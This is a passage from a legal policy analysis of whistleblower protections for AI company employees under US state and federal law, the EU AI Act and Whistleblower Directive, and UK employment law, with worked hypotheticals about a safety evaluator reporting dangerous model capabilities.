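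Employees may gain more from a sentence that SB 315 adds to the Whistleblower Act. It forbids retaliation against any employee who discloses in good faith "any violation" of the new act. Unlike the Whistleblower Act's main provisions, the sentence does not list who may receive a report. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a journalist that her company had lied about catastrophic risk, whereas SB 53 and section 740 would not. But a court might conclude that legislators did not intend such a large change and limit the sentence to reports made to the usual recipients. An employee who relied on the literal reading before a court had accepted it would be taking a considerable risk.

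Employees will also have fewer violations to report at first, because large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports apply from January 2027.

The act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports made "under Section 30" from the state's public records law, but section 30 isn't about employees' reports. Legislators almost certainly meant section 20. Until they correct this, someone could argue that the exemption does not cover whistleblowers' reports to the state.

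### Connecticut

Connecticut also passed whistleblower rules for frontier AI developers that do business in the state. Governor Ned Lamont signed them on 27 May 2026 as part of a broader law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), and they took effect on 1 October.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses SB 53's definition of a covered employee and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk omits models that evade their developer's control. To be protected, a covered employee who warns that a model might do this would need to connect the danger to a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or one of the listed crimes.

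The law's ban on retaliation forbids a developer to have or enforce a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish employees for protected reports. Few companies would put such a policy in writing. If a manager fires a researcher for making a protected report, the state would have to argue that the dismissal itself amounted to making or enforcing a policy.

Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027 and give employees who use it "reasonable updates" rather than monthly ones. The Attorney General can seek an injunction and a small civil penalty, but the section does not expressly let employees sue.

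### Texas

An employee in Texas who warns of a danger that breaks no law usually has no claim under state law if her company fires her for it. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI and a significant AI employer, has its headquarters there.

The Texas Whistleblower Act protects only public employees. Other statutes protect private employees in particular settings, such as hospitals, but Texas has no general whistleblower law for the private sector. Texas courts have made one narrow exception to at-will employment. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court let employees sue if they were fired solely for refusing to commit a crime.

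A safety researcher would have trouble using that exception. It protects employees who refuse to commit a crime, not those who give warnings, and the refusal must be the only reason for the dismissal. If the company fired her partly for missing a deadline, she would lose. Under California's two-step test, employees can win even when the company had a second reason.

In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court declined to create broader protection for private-sector whistleblowers. A nurse said that her hospital had fired her for reporting a colleague. The court left the matter to legislators, who had chosen to protect particular groups of workers by statute. A Texas court is therefore unlikely to create an exception for AI safety warnings.

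### Which state's law protects a remote worker

Courts usually apply the employment law of the state where an employee does most of her work. If a researcher works from home in Austin for a company in San Francisco, Texas law will probably govern her dismissal. California's Labor Code would not normally apply to her just because her employer has its headquarters there.

The answer is less clear if she regularly works in San Francisco, or if managers there decided to fire her because of a report she made during a visit. She could then argue that enough happened in California for its law to apply. She would have a stronger case if she spent half her time there than if she flew in twice a year.

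The states' whistleblower laws give only partial guidance on whether they protect employees who work in other states. Illinois defines an employer as one with at least one employee "in this State", according to LegalFix's *Whistleblower Act*. A company with a Chicago office meets that definition, but its employee in Austin may or may not be able to use the law. New York's Section 740 lets an employee sue in the New York county where her employer has its principal place of business. That rule only determines where in New York a case can be heard, so a court could still decide that the law does not protect people who work outside the state.

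An employment contract may specify which state's law applies, but that choice cannot always remove an employee's protection. Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employer generally cannot require someone who lives and works mainly in California to give up the protection of California law for disputes that arise there, unless the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate that term. A contract that specified California law might help the researcher in Austin, but a court could find that the parties cannot extend a California statute to work done in Texas.

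An employee who moves from San Francisco to Austin and keeps the same job may therefore lose most of her protection without signing anything.

### One warning in four states

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer has offices in San Francisco, New York City, Chicago and Austin. In early 2027, a safety evaluator finds that its new model can give an amateur expert-level help in making a nerve agent. She reasonably believes that an attack could kill hundreds of people. The company publishes her results accurately, follows its own framework and decides to release the model anyway. None of this breaks any law. The company then fires her because of what she does next.

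The table gives the likely result under state law if she works in each office, along with some variations on her case.

| What the employee does | California | New York | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator warns her supervisor | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| She goes straight to her state's Attorney General | Protected | Protected only if an exception applies | Protected | Not protected |
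| She expects five deaths rather than hundreds, and warns her supervisor | Not protected | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| A product manager with no safety duties warns her own supervisor | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| The evaluator refuses to help with the release | Not protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| She tells a journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

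In New York, the evaluator could probably report directly to the Attorney General, because the company's leaders know about her results and have decided to release the model. She would still be safer sending her supervisor a written objection first and waiting for an answer.

If the company had lied about her tests, the product manager in California could then report the false statement under section 1102.5, and an employee in Illinois could at least argue that the state's new law protected her for going to the press. The lie would make no difference under Texas law, so an employee there would have to look for a federal statute that covered it.

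## What does federal law protect now, and what would Congress's bills add?

Congress has never passed a whistleblower law for the whole private sector. It has passed laws on particular subjects, and the ones that help most at AI companies concern securities fraud. An engineer in Texas whose company lies about a model's safety, for example, may have a claim under federal law if the lie misled investors. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from federal employees.

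### Sarbanes-Oxley and public companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron fraud. Section 806 protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or another federal offence of defrauding shareholders. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, their supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

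Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an evaluator from retaliation if she reports a possible fraud on shareholders, such as a public company's claim in its annual report that a model passed cyberattack tests she knows it failed. It does not cover a complaint that the company described the failure accurately but released the model anyway.

The employee has 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She can win her job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The company cannot keep her out of court by relying on an arbitration agreement she signed when she was hired.

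Section 806 uses the same two-step test as California, in which the employee first shows that her report was a contributing factor. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that she does not also have to show that the company meant to punish her. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's clients on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew it, and UBS later fired him. A jury found in his favour, but an appeals court had thrown out the verdict because the trial judge did not require proof of retaliatory intent.

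So a manager who replaces an outspoken safety evaluator with someone easier to work with may have broken the law, even if he bears her no ill will. But in 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict a second time. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, and the appeals court held that his report must actually have contributed to the decision.

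### Which AI companies are public

Section 806 covers employees of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which have been public for years. It also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in a public company's consolidated accounts, including Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. However, many DeepMind employees work in London, and American courts have generally refused to apply section 806 to people who work abroad. Whether the law covers xAI employees depends on the same test, applied to xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

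NDTV's *Trump To Host OpenAI, Google, Meta Chiefs At White House* reported in late September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming to go public as early as November. Section 806 applies once a company registers its shares under the Securities Exchange Act or has to file regular reports with the SEC, which normally happens around the time of the listing.

Going public also gives employees more to report, because the company starts making detailed statements to investors that must be true. A false statement in a prospectus about how a company tests its models could be securities fraud. But general warnings in the prospectus can weaken an employee's case. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of potential "existential risks to humanity", according to a Financial Times report cited by NDTV. After such a broad warning, an employee would struggle to argue that investors were not told AI might be dangerous.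 She would have a stronger case if the company had described a particular safeguard that it did not have.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. An evaluator at a testing firm hired by Alphabet could at least argue that the firm may not punish her for reporting fraud by Alphabet.

### Dodd-Frank and private companies

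The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more useful to employees of companies that are still private. A private company also breaks securities law if it deceives the venture capital funds and employees who hold its shares. The act lets a whistleblower sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and recover double back pay.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects an employee from retaliation only if she has reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data centre company Digital Realty, said it fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC. He could not sue under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act either, because he had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint.

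The ruling gives employees a reason to write to the SEC before telling their managers, although most companies would prefer to hear first. Neither statute protects an employee of a private AI company who tells only her supervisor that investors have received false test results. California's section 1102.5 would protect her if she worked in that state, but Texas has no such law. Several appeals courts have also held that arbitration agreements still apply to Dodd-Frank retaliation claims.

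### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 in a settlement with the SEC because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

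In July 2024, two months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers, lawyers for unnamed OpenAI employees relied on the rule in a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. They alleged that the company's agreements did four things:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
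- Employees had to waive their right to whistleblower awards.
- Employees could not disclose that the agreements existed.

The lawyers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement with a nondisclosure clause, tell past and present employees that they could report to the government, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Senator Grassley also wrote to Altman that year about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

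The SEC normally investigates in private and announces a case only when it files or settles one, so people who file complaints may never learn whether it investigated and found nothing or didn't investigate at all.

Even a full victory at the SEC would have had a limited effect, because Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. It does not stop a company from forbidding staff to tell other agencies that a model could help someone make a weapon. Employees also generally can't sue under the rule.

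### Trade secrets and government contracts

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations of law. It also lets a person who sues over retaliation use the trade secret in court if she files it under seal. The section counts contractors and consultants as employees. Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and a company that leaves it out of an employee's agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee under the act.

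The immunity covers liability under trade secret law but doesn't expressly excuse a breach of contract. A company can therefore still sue under a confidentiality agreement, leaving the employee to argue that enforcing the agreement would violate public policy.

Federal law already protects some private-sector staff who warn of dangers that break no law. 41 U.S.C. 4712 and a similar statute on defence contracts protect employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials, or a manager responsible for investigating. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all won defence contracts in 2025. But courts could require a close connection between the danger and the government contract. An engineer who worked on a model for the Pentagon would then have a much better claim than a colleague who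 tested a consumer chatbot.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main bill in Congress, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would remove the need for any link to investors or government contracts. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and a product manager would have the same rights as a safety researcher. The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It has no thresholds for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a five-person start-up and to a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

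Contract red-teamers, whom SB 53 leaves out, would gain the most, though those who work for a separate testing firm would be only partly protected. The firm could not punish an evaluator for reporting a client's dangerous model, because the bill does not require the danger to come from her own employer. But the AI company could cancel its contract with the firm, because it does not pay the evaluator and so is not her employer.

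The bill protects two kinds of report. The simpler kind concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let a person or a foreign entity acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer who finds that hundreds of people could copy a model's weights unnoticed would not have to connect the lapse to a catastrophe or a violation of the company's framework, as under SB 53. However, a lapse that exposes only weights that were state of the art a year ago may not count. A lapse that lets a model copy itself out of the company's systems might not count either, unless some person could acquire the model.

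The other kind concerns an "AI violation", which is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, so an employee who expected a model's failure to kill five people could use it, as could one who foresaw a serious cyberattack with no deaths.

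The words "failure to appropriately respond" limit the bill's protection to employees who disclose that someone has responded badly to a danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe it more broadly, as protecting employees who disclose a danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and writes to the Attorney General the same day. The company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. She would have a much stronger case if its managers had read her results and then approved the release.

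Such failures may already have happened. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. An employee who took such a warning to Congress would still have to identify a specific danger created by the weak oversight.

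Violations of state law do not count as AI violations. An employee who reports only that her company has ignored the safety framework it published under SB 53 would have to rely on state law for protection, unless the breach also endangered the public or violated a federal statute.

### Who could receive a report under the bill

An employee could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also report to a supervisor, or to anyone at the company who she reasonably believes has authority to act. If she reasonably but wrongly believed that a company lawyer had this authority, she would still be protected, which is not certain under SB 53. She would not have to tell the company first, although New York's section 740 often requires that.

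Sarbanes-Oxley refers to a "Federal" agency, but the bill omits that word. A researcher in San Francisco who warned New York's Attorney General could therefore argue that the bill protected her. It is much less clear whether the bill also covers disclosures to foreign regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office. The bill does not cover disclosures to the press or the public.

### Proving retaliation and winning damages

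The bill combines the procedure of Sarbanes-Oxley with the more generous remedies of Dodd-Frank.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Pending |
| Employers | Public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Public and private | Public and private |
| Subject of the report | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Violations of securities law | Security lapses, federal violations, and failures to respond to specific dangers |
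| A report only to the employer | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Where a claim starts | Department of Labor | Federal court | Department of Labor |
| Back pay | Single | Double | Double |
| Arbitration agreements | Not enforceable | Usually enforceable | Not enforceable |

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee could go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not made a final decision within 180 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill proposes a six-year period for claims. That figure could mislead employees, because it applies to the lawsuit, which an employee can bring only after filing a complaint with the department. The bill adopts the complaint procedure of a federal law on airline whistleblowers, which sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who spent four months negotiating over her shares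 before filing might lose the right both to complain and to sue.

The bill has a similar gap on the burden of proof. For complaints filed with the department, it uses the airline law's test, which has the same two steps as California's. It does not specify a test for lawsuits, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley expressly uses the same test for both. A company could argue that the bill's phrase "because of" requires an employee who sues to prove that she would have kept her job had she not reported. A judge might well reject that argument, since the employee would face a harder test only because the department had been slow. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the bill.

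Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. At the median pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers, doubled back pay for one year without work would be about $1.1 million if a court counted equity, and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it did not. The bill has no civil penalty or reward for whistleblowers.

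Contracts could not waive these rights, and employers could not require arbitration first. The Federal Arbitration Act prevents California from making the same arbitration rule, but Congress can make exceptions to it.

The bill would do less about agreements that keep people quiet. It would prevent employees from signing away their rights but, unlike SB 53, wouldn't ban such agreements, so a company could still include an intimidating clause and rely on staff not knowing that it was void. The bill also doesn't require companies to tell employees about their rights or to run an anonymous reporting channel.

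### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so supporters of stalled proposals often try to attach them to it.

S. 1792 protects contractors as well as employees through its definition of a "covered individual". Sayidali and colleagues credit the senators' proposal, amendment 6115, with extending protection to contractors, but that is not a reason to prefer it to S. 1792. The amendment's advantage was a better chance of reaching a vote.

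The Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest of the three proposals. They think all three get most things right, including protection for internal and external reports, though they say this of the draft act only "to an extent".

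The draft's other provisions might matter to employees just as much. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. An employee who saw her company hide an incident could then report a violation of federal law. That violation would count as an AI violation under S. 1792 and would also fall under California's section 1102.5.

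### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

Grassley introduced S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he did not control when, or whether, Cassidy's committee would take up the bill. The 22 organisations that backed it in June 2025 addressed their letter to Cassidy.

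In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked efforts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Grassley's was presumably one of them. If so, his own party stopped a bill that three Republicans had sponsored. We can't infer much from one objection about how the full Senate would vote, because the senator who objects may dislike the bill or may only want a committee to examine it first.

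Republican leaders were reluctant to pass any AI legislation at the time. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported on 29 September that House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The day before, he had told Fox Business that Congress did not need to "hyper-regulate" AI, because that would make the country lose the race to China. Separate bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

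### Where the bills stood in December 2026

S. 1792 was still pending in November, and its best remaining chance was the defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk reports that the Senate failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July, by 50 votes to 46, because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. Senators therefore did not get the usual opportunity to vote on amendment 6115.

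On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add restrictions on chip exports to it. Negotiators can include a provision that neither chamber has voted on, so the whistleblower amendment could still have become law as part of the bill.

If S. 1792 has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI investigations that members plan for the new session. Republicans will no longer choose which bills reach the floor, which removes one obstacle to a new version of the bill. President Trump, who has opposed curbs on the industry, could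 still veto it.

### Would preemption remove SB 53's whistleblower rules?

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law on the same subject. S. 1792 contains no preemption clause, so employees could presumably use it alongside SB 53. The Great American AI Act, by contrast, would for three years preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

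Whether that would include SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on what counts as regulating development. A company would argue that the rules do regulate it, because sections 1107 to 1107.2 apply only to frontier developers and belong to an act about frontier AI. An employee would answer that these sections govern how a company treats its staff, not what models it can build. The employee's reading seems better if a court looks at each section separately, but the company's may prevail if the court treats SB 53 as a single law. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly preserving state employment law.

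Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive, because it applies to every industry and does not mention AI. But it would protect fewer reports if Congress displaced SB 53's duties to follow a framework and report incidents, because breaching those duties would no longer violate a valid state law. Equivalent federal duties would restore most of that protection, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes.

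Preemption would do the most harm in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, because no other state law there would replace section 1107.1's protection for employees who warn of dangers that break no law. Unless Congress had passed its own whistleblower rules, a safety evaluator in San Francisco who warned that a legal release could kill hundreds of people would be no better protected than one in Texas. Employees in New York and Illinois would lose much less, because the general whistleblower laws of both states already cover dangers.

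By September, Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under that version, California could keep its whistleblower rules if they were at least as strict as the federal ones.

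Comparing the federal and California protections could be difficult. If Congress also adopted the protections in S. 1792, they would cover more people and more dangers than section 1107.1, but S. 1792 lacks SB 53's requirement that large developers run an anonymous channel. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find California's less stringent and strike down the channel requirement with the rest. Employees would keep the stronger version of each protection if the court compared the laws one provision at a time.

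In September, senators were working on their own proposal. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and it too would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

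## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom require?

The European Union and the United Kingdom protect AI company employees through general whistleblower laws that cover every industry, not through laws written for AI companies. Both sets of laws protect some employees who go to the press, which SB 53 and New York's section 740 do not. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Dublin, so these laws already apply to many people who work on frontier models.

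### How the AI Act uses the Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety, data protection and financial services. The Directive predates the EU's main law on AI, the AI Act of 2024. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, therefore applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

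That protection began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had warned that until then the Directive would not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that existing product safety rules might already cover some of these reports. An employee who reported a breach in June 2026 and lost her job in September may have to argue about whether her protection depends on the date of her report or the date she lost her job.

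A directive works through national laws, so an employee in Dublin would sue under Irish law and one in Paris under French law. The Directive sets minimum protections, and some countries provide more.

### Breaches of law, not dangers

The Directive protects reports of breaches of law, including reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no rule, much like section 1102.5 in California.

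The AI Act reduces the effect of this limit by making it illegal to neglect many dangers. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. An engineer could therefore report poorly protected weights without having to connect them to a catastrophic risk, a connection that SB 53 might require.

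An evaluator whose company releases a model that helps amateurs make weapons could report a failure to mitigate systemic risk. If the company replied that its safeguards were adequate, she would not have to prove it wrong, because the Directive requires only that she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true and concerned a breach.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the text. A company could therefore argue that a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model breaks no rule. The Commission considers that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, including its training. If so, the argument would be weak for a model that reaches the European market, but stronger for one that the company never meant to release.

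### Contractors, applicants and relatives

The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, former employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and job applicants who learn of one during recruitment. It also protects people who help the person reporting, and colleagues or relatives who might be punished at work because of the report, such as a researcher's husband who works for the same company.

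Contract red-teamers, whom SB 53 leaves out, therefore have protection in the EU even if a separate testing firm employs them. The Directive also protects the firm, because its definition of retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services. An AI company may not drop a testing firm because one of the firm's evaluators reported the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act pending in Congress would not prevent that. The Directive's definition also includes industry-wide blacklisting, although an employee could rarely prove that companies had informally agreed not to hire her.

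The Directive bars contracts from removing these rights, and this explicitly includes arbitration agreements signed before the dispute. A person who has reasonable grounds to think that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement and may disclose trade secrets on the same condition.

### Proving retaliation

In court, an employee must show that she made a report and suffered harm at work. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for what it did.

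This is easier for her than the first step in California. The Directive's presumption has no time limit, unlike California's 90-day presumption, though a gap of three years would help the company's case.

At the second step, California is stricter with employers because it requires clear and convincing evidence. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, and Irish courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. A company that can show only that it would probably have dismissed a researcher anyway could therefore win in Ireland but lose in California.

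### Going to the press

An employee can report directly to an authority without telling her employer first. She can also go public and keep her protection in any of these cases:

- She has reported to an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action within its deadline, which is three months or, in some cases, six.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could do irreversible damage.
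- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because the evidence might be destroyed.

This is close to the last resort that the Right to Warn letter requested, except that the letter covered risks in general and the Directive covers only breaches. The exception for danger could be important for AI, since nobody can take back model weights once they are public. But "manifest" suggests a danger that other people can see too, so an employee relying on the exception would want more than one ambiguous test result.

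### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) reported. Whistleblowers can report online in any official EU language and attach documents. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers, among other things, providers of general-purpose models, AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and suspected infringements that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

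An employee who uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool does not have to identify herself. The tool encrypts reports, and the AI Office limits which of its staff can see them. The AI Office can send her updates and ask further questions without learning who she is, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. This helps because a first report often leaves out something an investigator needs. Encryption does not protect her if she attaches a document that her company can trace to her account.

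According to Eucrim, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it reports on what it has done. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool.

Employees also need to choose the right channel. Besides its whistleblower tool, the AI Office runs a complaints tool open to any person or organisation and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Complaints are not anonymous, so an employee who uses the complaints tool by mistake gives her name to the AI Office.

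### What the code of practice asks of companies

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

The code's safety and security chapter calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. This includes telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. It also includes not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Examples of retaliation in the code include dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile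 workplace.

The second item goes further than the Directive because it covers risks even when no one has broken a law. It is also much harder to enforce. An employee cannot sue her company for breaking the code, and a company could argue that it need not follow every item because the code presents them as illustrations of a healthy culture. Still, a signatory that ignored its commitments would have more trouble showing that it complied with Article 55. An employee who reported such a signatory to the AI Office could reasonably say she was reporting a likely breach of the Act.

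### The present test in the United Kingdom

The Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, which left the EU before member states had to apply it. In England, Wales and Scotland, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who make a "qualifying disclosure". A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed kind of wrongdoing. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, damage to the environment and, since April 2026, sexual harassment. It also includes danger to the health or safety of any individual, so British law can protect a warning that the lawful release of an AI model might kill one person.

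UK law covers future dangers if they are "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal held that a likely breach of a legal obligation must be more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that reading to dangers, an evaluator who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will use a model to carry out an attack could lose protection. She could argue that the law requires only that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to die, and that a 5 per cent chance of a massacre already endangers them.

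The public interest test should cause little trouble. Tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is and who is responsible for it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026). The government notes that parties rarely dispute the test in practice, as summarised in National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*.

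UK whistleblower protections also cover reports about breaches of foreign law. A researcher in London can report that her company has broken the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53.

She can tell her employer or her own lawyer, or go straight to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator. To report to a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. There are more than 90 prescribed persons, each responsible for particular subjects, and the United Kingdom has no regulator for frontier AI. She can go to the press if she reasonably believes the information, does not act for personal gain and behaves reasonably in the circumstances. Usually she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation, but neither is required if the failure is exceptionally serious.

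A dismissed employee must show that her disclosure was the only or main reason, which is harder than showing that it was a contributing factor. If a company dismissed her mainly for missing deadlines and partly for her warnings, she would lose this claim. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) notes that the usual cap on unfair dismissal compensation does not apply, which could matter more than anything else to an employee with a large equity grant.

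### The consultation of autumn 2026

The UK government opened a consultation on 12 October 2026 that runs until 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The government's reasons for the review include the EU's Directive, the success of American reward schemes and a series of British scandals, according to HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

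The list of wrongdoing may not cover all the risks of frontier AI, which include risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. It already covers most threats to public safety, but it is more likely to miss a danger that is legal and does not directly threaten anyone's health. For example, an engineer who warned that a hostile state could easily steal his company's model weights might have to explain how the theft would break a law or put someone in danger. He would not need to if national security were added to the list.

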